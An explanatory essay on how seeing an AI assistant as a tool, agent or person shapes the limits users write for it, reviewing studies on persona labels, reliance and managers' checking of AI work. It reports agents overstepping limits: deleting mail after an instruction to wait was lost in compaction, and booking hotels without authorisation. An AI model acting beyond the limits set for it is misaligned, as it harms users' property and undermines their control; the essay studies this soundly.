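# How seeing an AI assistant as a tool, an agent or a person changes the constraints users give it

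## Tools, agents, persons and the constraints people set

An AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that takes requests in ordinary language. Many assistants now also act on those requests by reading files, sending messages, buying things and running code, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Anyone who gives such an assistant a task has to decide how much to spell out, including any *constraints*, or limits on how the assistant may do the task. Examples include a spending cap and the instruction "Don't send anything before I've read it."

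People's beliefs about the recipient change what they write. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe one long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The AI versions averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the human versions. In the AI versions, the professionals dictated outputs, sources and when the AI had to stop and check in.

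That comparison is between a person and a machine, so it doesn't show whether a persona alone (a name, a job title or a friendly manner given to the same assistant) changes the constraints people write. Nobody appears to have measured this directly. A simple experiment could randomly assign different personas to one assistant, let users instruct it, and score the limits they write down. The closest existing experiments either vary the description of the AI and measure beliefs, or vary the label and measure how carefully people check the work.

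### Three views of a mailbox assistant

Suppose a user gives an assistant access to a mailbox and types "clear out my old mail". The user has not specified how old the mail must be, whether to delete or archive it, or whether a four-year-old lease counts. What the user expects to happen next depends on whether they see the assistant as a tool, an agent or a person.

On the *tool view*, an assistant does only what the user operates it to do. A user who holds this view expects it to work much like a mail program's clean-up command, which removes only messages past a certain age.

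On the *agent view*, the user sees the assistant as choosing its own steps towards a goal, but does not credit it with human judgement. A user who asks it to clear out a mailbox expects an emptier mailbox, however the assistant chooses to do it, which might include sending a few hundred unsubscribe requests.

On the *person view*, an assistant shares human common sense, memory, norms and conscience. A user who holds this view expects the assistant to keep the lease, throw out the shop offers and ask about anything doubtful, as a good secretary would.

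The division has a precedent in Daniel Dennett's argument that people can explain complex behaviour from a physical stance (what causes it), a design stance (what it is for) or an intentional stance (what the thing wants and believes). Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made one short video from each stance, presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The tool view is close to the design stance, but the intentional stance covers both the agent view and the person view, which need to be kept apart when considering constraints. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) supports this separation by treating the belief that an AI acts on its own and the belief that it feels as two mental models, which popular stories about AI tend to combine. Feeling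 is not quite the same as common sense or conscience, but a similar distinction applies, since a user can think that an assistant decides for itself how to work through the mailbox without thinking that it would hesitate over the lease. Believing that the assistant makes its own plans is a reason to write limits down, while believing that it would hesitate makes them seem unnecessary.

Few people see an AI assistant the same way all day. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, list five ways people approach agents at work (tool, intern, service provider, teammate, expert) and note that one system can move between them as the task changes. This is consultants' commentary, but research on software developers also suggests that people's views vary. According to *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), users who think they know less than the agent tend to treat it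 as a partner, and users who think they know much more treat it as a sophisticated tool or at best a junior partner. The shift can happen within a single document. In the study by Petridis and colleagues, one designer ordered the AI to report every day on a fixed set of questions, then told it to explore as widely as it saw fit.

AI developers also mix these views. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" in one passage and likens it to "a conscientious employee" in another. So it makes more sense to ask how a user views the assistant in a particular part of a task than to sort users into types. In the same sentence, a user may set an exact cut-off date for old mail, as if operating a tool, and trust the assistant to recognise which messages are precious.

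### Persona attribution and persona prompts

*Persona attribution* occurs when a user treats an assistant as having a character, role or mind, whether or not its maker gave it one. A *persona prompt* is text that tells the model to play a role. Attribution is something the user does, while the prompt is an input to the model, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

In *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, Miller (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 standing instructions not to use the first person, apologise, greet the user or otherwise sound like a colleague. Across 780 short conversations about programming, half with the instructions and half without, the ordinary output contained 1,233 human-sounding markers and the restricted output contained 33. The experiment measured only the text of this one model, and Miller says the most pressing open question is whether people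 who read the plainer text behave any differently.

Attribution can arise without any such prompt. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a paper on co-writing with AI, cites earlier findings that users project their own metaphors onto these systems and that the metaphors influence how users interact with them.

A role in a prompt is weak evidence of what its writer thinks the assistant is. One persona prompt in *From Correctness to Collaboration* reads "You are the best UI designer and your designs are loved by GenZ", and the researchers take it as a sign that the user expected an expert's help. They may be right, but many people write such lines because they have heard that it improves the output, without believing that the assistant is an expert.

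### What a mental model is

Each of the three views is shorthand for a *mental model*, meaning a user's working beliefs about what a system knows, can do and will do. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), an influential account of the idea, the psychologist Donald Norman distinguishes four things: the system itself, the accurate description a designer or teacher would give of it, the user's mental model, and the researcher's model of that mental model. Researchers can't observe a user's beliefs about an assistant directly, so they infer them from what users write and say, and can infer wrongly.

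Norman found that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people confuse similar devices. For example, he watched people use three types of pocket calculator. Only one type needed clearing before a new problem, yet people cleared all of them, often pressing the button several times. Similar caution made them reluctant to press it in the middle of a problem, in case it wiped too much. Norman thought the extra presses were fairly sensible because they took almost no effort, and using one rule for every machine meant people didn't have to remember how each one worked.

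Something similar probably happens in prompts. A user who ends every request with "do not delete anything" may have a specific fear about this assistant, or may have picked up an easy habit while using an earlier one. It is therefore risky to infer users' beliefs from the constraints they write, or their trust from the absence of constraints.

Even an inaccurate mental model can affect behaviour. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a "Theory of Machine", the counterpart of the way people reason about one another's minds, and notes that such beliefs form quickly once a system answers in natural language. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners often understood agents mainly through what they could see. A mailbox owner, for example, sees messages leave the inbox but may not see whether they were archived,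 moved to the trash or permanently deleted. The need for a constraint depends on which of these the agent does.

### Specifications and the kinds of constraint

A *specification* is everything the user states about a task: its goal, its context and its constraints. "Clear out my old mail" is a specification with only a goal. The professionals in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* drew on the same six parts for both recipients: the motivation for the project, goals and success criteria, milestones and deliverables, instructions about process and check-ins, dream outcomes, and open questions. Many constraints belong with the process instructions, but they can appear in any part. For example, "a report of at most two pages" is a deliverable that includes a length limit.

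Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, offer a test for telling a constraint from a goal. If removing a sentence leaves the main task intact and changes only the acceptable ways of doing it, the sentence is what they call a side constraint. In their example, a user asks the assistant to email Sarah about running late, but to show the draft before sending anything. Without the request to see the draft, the task is still to tell Sarah.

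For an assistant that can act, six kinds of constraint cover most of what users need to say.

| Kind | Example for the mailbox |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never delete anything permanently. |
| Scope | Work only in the Promotions folder. |
| Budget | Move no more than 500 messages. |
| Information boundary | Do not open mail from my doctor. |
| Duty to ask first | Show me the list before you remove anything. |
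| Stopping condition | Stop at the first message you cannot classify. |

People do write limits like these, at least when they program. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how well coding agents obey instructions, bases its categories on developers' real requests, review comments and complaints. Of its 2,836 separate constraints, 518 concern how far the agent's changes may reach. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gives examples such as "don't touch X" and a request to pause for review between phases. Developers work with precise instructions for a living, so their habits are a poor guide to what a mailbox owner will think to write.

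OpenAI, as a developer of AI assistants, takes a similar position in its *Model Spec*. It asks for an agreed "scope of autonomy" that sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money or data access it may use, and when it must pause for approval. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope.

Two kinds of constraint in the table, scope and the duty to ask first, are easy to confuse. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent failures that involve no attacker, separates them with two hotel examples. In the first, the user asks for a comparison of three hotels and the agent books a room without authorisation. In the second, the user asks for a booking and the agent makes it, as allowed, but skips the required check of confirming the final price. Similarly, an agent oversteps its scope if it deletes old mail when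 the user only asked which messages could go, but if the user asked for the clear-out and never saw a list, the problem is the lost chance to object. Students who tried out a general-purpose agent for *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) regretted delegating when the agent did something unauthorised, more than when it got something wrong, and they wanted confirmation before actions that were irreversible or visible to others.

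In the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes instructions from enforced permissions. An *instruction* is text that the model reads and may fail to follow. An *enforced permission* is a limit that software outside the model applies whatever the model attempts. For the mailbox, Google offers an enforced permission that lets an application read and send Gmail messages but not bypass the trash to delete them permanently.

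The difference has practical consequences. Wang and colleagues had an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b review an inbox and suggest deletions, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions. When a session grows longer than the model can take in, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. After compaction and a scripted message that prompted the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

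The team designed the experiment after a similar reported incident. The experiment used one model and scripted prompts, so it does not give a failure rate for assistants in general. It does show a failure that seeing an assistant as a person gives users no reason to expect, since a secretary who has agreed to wait would not forget the agreement over a long afternoon.

The user in that experiment had at least written the limit down. A *blind spot* is a constraint that users need but don't write because their mental model makes it seem unnecessary. Makers try to cover some blind spots themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a request much like the mailbox one, to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional mail. The preferred reply offers to show the list first and to archive instead of deleting. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the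 document.

### From a label to a lost message

Six steps connect what someone calls an assistant with what happens to the mail: label, belief, written constraints, gaps, supervision and repair. Suppose a company labels its mailbox assistant "Alex, your personal secretary". The user comes to believe Alex will show a secretary's judgement, and so types five words and no constraints, since spelling out the obvious takes effort and seems unnecessary. This leaves a gap, because no rule protects the lease. Supervision depends on what the user does while Alex works, and they may be away at lunch. Repair means recovering the lease from the trash, if it is there, and adding a rule for next time. Repair can also happen earlier and with less effort if the assistant asks a question before it starts.

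Different studies have tested different parts of this chain. Chen and colleagues tested the step from label to belief. Among their 470 participants, those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, than the other groups did. Petridis and colleagues compared what people write for two different recipients and asked about the beliefs behind the difference. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label affects supervision. They gave managers identical documents with planted errors, attributed to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. The label made no detectable difference across the whole sample. But among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts, those given the "AI employee" label caught about 16% fewer errors than those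 given the "AI tool" label. None of the managers had to write an instruction, so the study did not test the middle of the chain.

One step also does not guarantee the next. Employers write strict expense rules for people whose judgement they trust, and a user could see Alex as a person and still forbid it to delete anything. A user who writes no limits may still watch everything Alex does. People also revise their mental models as they use a system, so the influence runs in both directions. Someone who has lost a lease because of Alex is likely to expect less of a secretary's judgement from it, even if they still use the same label.

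## What changes when only the label changes

The step from label to belief is the easiest to test of the six that lead from a label to a lost message. Researchers can keep the assistant or its output the same, change only what they tell people about it, and assign the descriptions at random. Any difference between the groups then comes from the description. Several teams have run experiments like this since 2023, using descriptions that range from a five-minute video to a tag on a test score. Some measured what people came to believe, and others measured how much people relied on the answers or how well they checked finished work, but none asked participants to set limits for an assistant.

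### What people believe about the model

Chen and colleagues kept their three videos as similar as they could, varying only the section that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Each video ran for under five minutes, with the same narrator, similar graphics and the same account of how the models learn from data. In November 2024, the team showed American adults without special knowledge of AI either one video or none, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

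People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups combined. The gap came from ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering, which averaged 5.00 after the companion video and 4.47 otherwise, and for emotional capacities, which averaged 2.15 and 1.62. Ratings for bodily capacities stayed at the bottom of the scale in every group. The effect remained when the team left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond the script.

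The shift was modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale, and even after the companion video most people did not think language models felt much. The cognitive ratings probably matter more for someone writing instructions. A mailbox owner who thinks the assistant remembers Monday's conversation has less reason to repeat on Thursday that mail from the landlord must be kept.

The machine and tool videos hardly changed which capacities people attributed to language models, but they did change how people felt about using them. People's confidence that they could get a model to do what they wanted averaged 5.39 after the tool video, 5.15 after the machine video and 4.70 with no video. Trust in the models' output was also higher after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31), so the more human description did not bring more trust in this sample. Seeing the model as a tool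 could also lead users to overlook some risks, since someone who feels in control of the software may see no need for a spending cap.

In August 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 604 new people and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. Participants also answered factual questions with an assistant's help, either before or after rating the models. In the companion group, people who had already used the assistant rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not. The tool group showed a similar drop, from 5.33 to 4.79. The assistant contradicted itself in half of its responses, which would disappoint most people, and the drop was not reliable across all four groups combined. Still, it suggests that the beliefs people form from a description may fade once they start using the assistant.

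A subtler change in how a model is described may have no effect. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, varied whether a news story described the models with human or computational metaphors, and found no effect on the mental capacities people attributed to them. The 529 participants seem to have held fairly definite views. For thinking, they rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots, but not above adults. For experience, they rated it below adults, infants and animals, but not below robots. Stone's poster abstract gives no effect size, so a small effect is possible. A name or job title in a chat window is closer to Stone's metaphors than to a five-minute video that presents a model as a social partner, so a name alone probably has only a small effect on belief too.

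### What people do with the answers

In their follow-up, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the videos changed how much people relied on an assistant. Each participant answered eight difficult two-choice questions after reading responses from "Theta", an assistant the researchers had invented. They made half of Theta's responses wrong and half self-contradictory, so that some had both flaws and some had neither. One self-contradictory response included the claims that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that all diving in the area is banned. The researchers then counted how often a person's final answer matched Theta's.

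The videos made almost no difference to that number. Answers matched Theta's 77% of the time after the companion video, 76% with no video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the tool video, and differences that small could easily be chance. But the machine video did make people less likely to match a response that contradicted itself. They did so 57% of the time, compared with an average of 62%.

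That caution is useful, but it applies to a flaw anyone can see in the text. Participants overall matched Theta's answer more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). The team had chosen questions outside common knowledge, and suggests that many people already held mistaken beliefs.

A video could change people's beliefs about a model without changing their reliance on it if some of the mental states they attribute to it increase reliance and others reduce it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT for consciousness, for ten mental states related to intelligence (such as planning and memory) and for ten related to experience (such as fear and pleasure). The same people guessed which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change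 their answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The choices actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control the advice.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice much more often. Those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often, and there was strong evidence against any positive link between attributing consciousness to ChatGPT and taking its advice. Yet people who attributed more consciousness to it also said they trusted it more in general, so questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

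Colombatto and colleagues did not vary any label, so their results show which beliefs correlate with reliance but not whether those beliefs cause it. If they do, that would help explain the flat results for Theta, because the companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about the same amount and the two could have offset each other. A persona such as "senior analyst" would also affect reliance more than "your friend", because it suggests competence without suggesting feelings.

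Only one of these experiments let people write to the system whose description varied. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), the researchers asked 310 people to try out a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their wellbeing, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

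People were more likely to believe that the chatbot cared than that it was malicious. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those told it cared believed this, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and only 44% of those told it was malicious. People who believed it cared also found it more trustworthy and effective, and they wrote to it more warmly as the conversation went on. People who believed it was malicious wrote more negatively.

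A chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, so warm users tended to get warmer replies, which then seemed to confirm their belief about the chatbot. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, and they found that the descriptions had stronger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

The comparison by belief is weaker evidence than the comparison between assigned groups, because people who accept that a chatbot cares about them may already write more warmly. A friendlier tone also doesn't mean that users set fewer limits, and a chat about their wellbeing gives them little to limit. But the loop matters for any assistant that answers in natural language. If a mailbox owner writes to "Alex" as they would to a secretary and gets a polite reply, it will feel like evidence of a secretary's judgement, even though it shows only that the model matches the user's manner.

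### Checking the work of ALEX-3

Wiles and colleagues studied supervision rather than belief. Their trial registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), set out the plan that January, shortly before the experiment began. Human resources managers would receive job descriptions and finance managers would receive budget documents, both with planted errors. Of the 1,261 managers who answered a first survey, 857 returned for the experiment, and the researchers analysed data from the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to get through as many of five documents as possible.

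The three descriptions differed in more than the label. The AI tool group read that they themselves had drafted the documents with a recently adopted tool. The AI employee group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, a direct report who had joined the team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The human employee group read much the same about a person called Alex. A manager might well check a new tool's drafts more carefully than those of a colleague of six months, whatever either is called. The human group is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because Alex had the same six months and the same place on the chart, and managers did not check Alex's work less carefully than the tool's.

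The main measure of checking was an F1 score, which combines recall (R), the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged, and precision (P), the share of the flags that marked real errors. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so it runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a manager misses errors or flags passages that were fine.

The AI employee label had no detectable effect on any main outcome in the sample as a whole. Inattention may explain a little of this, since more than a fifth of the AI tool group could not correctly name the drafts' source afterwards. The label did reduce checking among the roughly 23% of surveyed managers whose firms list AI agents on organisation or work charts. According to a preliminary draft of the paper, dated March 2026, the average F1 score in these firms was 0.44 under the AI tool label and about 0.07 lower under the AI employee label. Recall fell from 37% to about 30%.

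HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July 2026 version of the paper in which the relative drop is the same, and still found only among managers at these firms.

The managers could also ask for a second reviewer. Almost everyone did when it was free, so the researchers added a version in which managers who asked gained money if they had missed more than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most of them. In firms with AI agents on the chart, 50% of managers made this request when the AI was labeled a tool. Labeling it an employee raised the figure by 22 percentage points.

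Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), one of the researchers, called this "passing the buck" in Rogelberg's Fortune article *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). That may be part of the explanation, but these managers were missing most of the errors, so asking for help was often the right choice. Under the AI employee label, their decision whether to ask matched their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often. Some may have asked because they knew they had not looked very hard.

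Managers also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI. In firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, managers who read about an AI tool kept 51 points for themselves and gave 19 to the AI. Those who read about an AI employee kept about 9 fewer points and gave the AI about 8 more.

The extra requests for review are the firmest of these findings, and the shift in responsibility is suggestive. The contrast between firms with and without AI agents on the organisation chart is statistically significant at the 1% level for the paid request and at the 5% level for the F1 score, but only at the 10% level for responsibility. If the 23% share held among the 813, the subgroup contains roughly 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each label. The public part of the registration does not mention splitting managers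 by organisation chart, and the analysis plan attached to it is not public.

Popular accounts of the experiment have often omitted that the result applies to a subgroup, managers at firms with AI agents on the organization chart. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the same 18% for managers in general, along with drops and rises in accountability that match the draft's figures for the subgroup. Even the researchers' public summary, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, omits the condition. Krass includes it in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, as does The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story. The omission matters because most managers work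 at firms without AI agents on the chart, and those managers, if anything, checked slightly better when the work was labelled as an AI employee's.

Reports also differ on whether the label changes attitudes. Rogelberg writes that managers who read about an AI employee were 7% more worried about losing their roles and 10% less trusting of how their workplace would use AI. The March draft reports no effect of the label on worries about job security. In its first survey, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate did worry more and trust less, but this is a correlation, and their firms differ from others in many other ways.

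### Why a label may need an institution behind it

Wiles and colleagues explain the pattern with an old idea from the sociology of organisations, that people start to act on a category once their organisation formally treats it as real. A manager whose firm has no AI employees can read that ALEX-3 is a direct report, but has no habits for managing one, and will probably check the drafts like any other AI output. At a firm that lists agents on its organisation chart, an AI direct report is familiar. One executive told the researchers about an agent with a job description, a clear role and performance targets. Presumably somebody chose that agent, set it up and is responsible for maintaining it, and a manager there may assume that person has done their job.

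Emma Wiles has suggested two versions of this assumption to reporters. According to The Star, managers may feel that an AI employee's mistakes are the responsibility of the technical team, or of the executives who wanted AI employees in the first place. According to HCAMag, managers tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. The two versions suggest different ways to improve checking, neither of which the experiment tested. If managers think the mistakes are somebody else's problem, it should help to name one person responsible for each agent, as Wiles recommends. If they think somebody has already tested the agent, telling them how often it makes mistakes might help more.

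Differences between the firms could also explain the pattern. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not do the same with the organisation charts, and firms that list AI agents are larger and keener on AI. The researchers found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but they could not rule out differences in experience. Perhaps the AI employees at these firms are better tested than the AI tools, and the managers had correctly learned to check them less, then carried that habit into an experiment where it did not apply. A cleaner test would take a firm that is about to add its agents to the chart and start with randomly chosen departments.

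These managers may not know that they check less. In the first survey, 66% of managers at firms with AI agents on the chart said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other firms.

A label can also matter without an organisation chart. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had education experts review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a human's or an AI's. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human label. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The researchers attribute over half of the effect to experts who thought the algorithm was more able and more responsible for the score, although these beliefs were not randomly assigned.

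This experiment compared an AI with a human, a bigger contrast than between an AI tool and an AI employee, so it doesn't refute the argument about institutions. It does suggest that a label's effect depends on what it implies about ability and responsibility, and an organisation chart is one way to make those implications believable.

Responsibility can also move towards the person. According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), pairing an employee with AI on morally sensitive decisions, such as lending or hiring, can leave the employee with more responsibility than they deserve. The paper links responsibility to how much autonomy each party seems to have, which may explain why the two results differ. An AI that merely assists a loan officer leaves the decision with the officer, whereas ALEX-3 had its own job and produced the drafts itself. If so, the more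 a company presents an assistant as acting on its own, the less responsible its users will feel for the outcome.

For the mailbox, this means the name "Alex, your personal secretary" may have little effect on someone who installs the program at home and knows the name is marketing. It could have more effect at work if the employer set up the assistant, gave it a place in the team and told staff to send it their requests.

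### Violations that nobody notices

People learn which limits they need partly by seeing what goes wrong, so weaker checking affects the constraints they set. A mailbox owner who never notices the missing lease will type the same five words next month, and the month without apparent trouble will be a reason to think they were enough. The instruction will still lack the rule it needed, so the assistant may repeat the mistake.

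The experiment's figures give a rough idea of how much a small drop in checking could delay this. Suppose an assistant keeps breaking the same unwritten limit, and the user spots each violation with the same probability as the managers spotted planted errors. At a recall of 37%, the user notices the problem after 2.7 violations on average and has about a 10% chance of missing five in a row. At 30%, the average is 3.3 violations and the chance rises to about 17%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often people notice violations of limits they never wrote down.

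The real numbers are probably worse, because the managers knew that their job was to find errors, and the errors were on the page. If an assistant opens a message from the user's doctor or forwards one to the wrong person, the inbox may still look tidy, and someone who checks only the finished work would find nothing wrong. Users are also unlikely to look for violations of a limit they never thought of.

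Asking for a second reviewer solves part of the problem. A colleague might spot the missing lease and move it back, but the next request will have the same gap unless the colleague tells the person who wrote the first one. The more people share the checking, the easier it is for a correction never to reach that person.

Even when users notice a violation, they may not add a rule if they blame the assistant. Krass quotes a manager whose organisation named its AI agent Kevin, and people there respond to errors by asking "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Wiles told HCAMag that people who find an error in a spreadsheet usually think they made it, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might think Steve did. A user who blames Alex for the lost lease may complain to Alex, or switch to another assistant and give it the same five words.

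## Why a writer leaves a constraint unsaid

Someone who types "clear out my old mail" leaves out almost everything that matters about the job, as people usually do when they make requests. They could hardly ask each other for anything if they had to state every limit. Most omissions do no harm, because the writer has guessed correctly what the reader will fill in. With an AI assistant, the writer makes the same kind of guess with less information.

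### What people leave out for one another

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described this habit as part of a general expectation that people in a conversation cooperate. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Listeners have to guess when they are told too little, but extra information can also mislead them because they look for a reason it was included.

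*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people heard "pick up the tall cup." They looked at the tall cup sooner when a short cup was also in view, since the word "tall" would be pointless without one. Listeners showed no sign of this inference when the experimenters had said the speaker had an impairment that affects language and the speaker also used words oddly.

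The second half of the maxim discourages people from writing constraints. An experienced secretary who is told "don't throw away my lease" may wonder why they needed to be told. A partial list of limits can also mislead, because "keep anything from my bank" can suggest that everything else may be thrown away.

How much a request has to spell out depends on *common ground*, the knowledge that two people assume they share and so leave unstated. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan explained how people build it. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood, perhaps with a nod or a sensible reply. They continue until both think they have understood each other well enough for their purpose.

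An assistant's reply often gives little evidence of this kind. "Sure, I'll clear out your old mail" repeats the part of the request that was already clear, but doesn't show what will happen to the lease.

Before a partner replies, people estimate what that partner knows. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, attribute to Clark the view that people base this estimate on the communities the partner belongs to and on their earlier interactions with the partner. Someone from Edinburgh can mention the Scott Monument to another local, but might describe it to a visitor as "the tall pointy one". In an experiment that Wu and Cai cite, people describing postcards of New York used place names alone once they believed their partner was a fellow New Yorker, and gave fuller descriptions otherwise.

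Both kinds of evidence can mislead people about an assistant. A language model can discuss Edinburgh landmarks, tenancy law and office etiquette as if it belonged to each community, so users can assume that it knows what they know. But general knowledge is not common ground, a distinction Wu and Cai also make in their theory. An assistant that can explain every clause of a lease may not know that the user is in a dispute with the landlord. Shared history misleads when the user remembers an earlier conversation that the assistant has no record of.

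People may also make less effort to take a machine's perspective. *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension* notes that in earlier experiments on spatial directions, people relied more on their own viewpoint when their partner was a computer. Someone who does the same when asking an assistant to sort their email could forget that it never heard the phone call that made an otherwise dull message important.

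What a user needs to say also depends on how much the machine decides for itself. *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, a two-year observational study of people working with a remote robot, suggests that the causes of disrupted common ground vary with the level of autonomy. For example, an assistant needs a definition of "old" to list old messages, but to delete them it also needs a way to identify the ones the user values.

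### When a constraint is worth writing

Wu and Cai express the balance between effort and understanding as a formula. In a simplified form, a speaker with a message m chooses the utterance u that gives the lowest total of two costs:

−log P(m | u) − log P(u)

P(m | u) is the speaker's estimate of the chance that the partner will arrive at m after hearing u. The first cost is therefore high when the speaker expects a misunderstanding, and the second is high when the wording is rare or elaborate.

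Suppose a user's full message is "clear out my old mail, but show me the list before you delete anything". In some of their illustrations, Wu and Cai set a penalty of 0.05 for each added descriptor, and the clause about the list could count as one. A user who thinks there is a 99% chance that "clear out my old mail" alone conveys the full message can gain at most 0.01 by adding the clause, less than the penalty, so they leave it out. A user who puts the chance at 80% can gain up to 0.22, so they add it. Adding the clause can be worthwhile only when the user puts the chance below about 95%.

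This shows how confidence in a reader becomes an omission, but it leaves out two things that matter for constraints. The formula treats every misunderstanding as equally bad, whether it concerns a cup or a lease. It also deals only with understanding, and an assistant can register a limit and still break it. A simple decision rule covers both points. The rule is an illustration and not an established result, and its numbers are invented:

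Write a constraint when (believed fall in the chance of violation) × (loss from a violation) > (cost of writing it).

Suppose that writing the clause "ask before deleting" takes a user 1 minute, and that losing an important message would lead to 500 minutes of phone calls and paperwork. The clause is worth writing if the user believes it lowers the chance of such a loss by more than 1 in 500.

| View of the assistant | Believed fall | Value of the clause | Decision |
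|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.001 | 0.5 minutes | Omit |
| Tool | 0 | 0 minutes | Omit |
| Agent | 0.02 | 10 minutes | Write |

A user who sees the assistant as a person has little reason to tell it to ask before cleaning up a mailbox, because a good secretary would ask anyway. A user who sees it as a tool expects the clean-up command to follow a fixed rule, which leaves no decision to ask about. To a user who sees it as an agent, the assistant may use any method that makes the mailbox emptier, unless the user rules some out.

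Now suppose the true chance of losing an important message is 0.03 without the clause and 0.01 with it. Leaving the clause out saves 1 minute but loses 10 expected minutes. For users who hold the person view or the tool view, the clause is a blind spot, because it fails the test on the figure they believe but passes on the true one. Even with the clause, the remaining 0.01 chance means an expected loss of 5 minutes.

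Adding an unnecessary constraint does less harm than omitting a necessary one. A user might forbid permanent deletion in an application whose Gmail permission already rules it out. The clause seems worth writing given the user's estimate of the risk, and although it has no effect, the user loses only a minute.

Two users can omit the same clause for different reasons. The reduction in risk that a user expects from a clause is the chance of a violation without it, multiplied by the share of violations it would prevent. A trusting user thinks a violation is very unlikely anyway. A cynical user may think the assistant constantly deletes important mail but ignores instructions, so the clause would prevent nothing. Telling the trusting user how often assistants delete the wrong thing might change their mind, but it would only confirm the cynic's opinion. The cynic needs evidence that instructions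 work, or an enforced permission that doesn't rely on the assistant following them.

Users can also misjudge the loss. Someone who believes they could recover any message from the trash in 20 minutes would value even a 0.02 fall in the probability of that loss at only 0.4 minutes, so they would also leave the clause out if they saw the assistant as an agent.

A clause can also take up the writer's time after it is typed. If checking the list takes 4 minutes, "ask before deleting" takes 5 minutes in all, and the break-even fall rises to 0.01. For someone who sees the assistant as a person, spelling out the obvious may also feel rude. That view would then discourage the clause in two ways, by making it seem less useful and less pleasant to write.

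The rule assumes that the user has thought of the clause. Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, identify three things people must work out when they prompt a language model: what the task should be, how to give the instructions, and what to expect in the output. Someone who has never wondered whether "clear out" means archive or delete can't decide whether to specify it. The omission looks the same as a deliberate one, but a reminder could be enough to fix it.

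### How beliefs about a partner change the wording

Branigan and colleagues review a series of experiments that tested whether people word things differently for a partner they think is less capable. Participants played a typed picture-matching game and believed that their partner in another room was either a person or a computer. The partner was always a program that gave scripted replies, so only the participants' beliefs differed.

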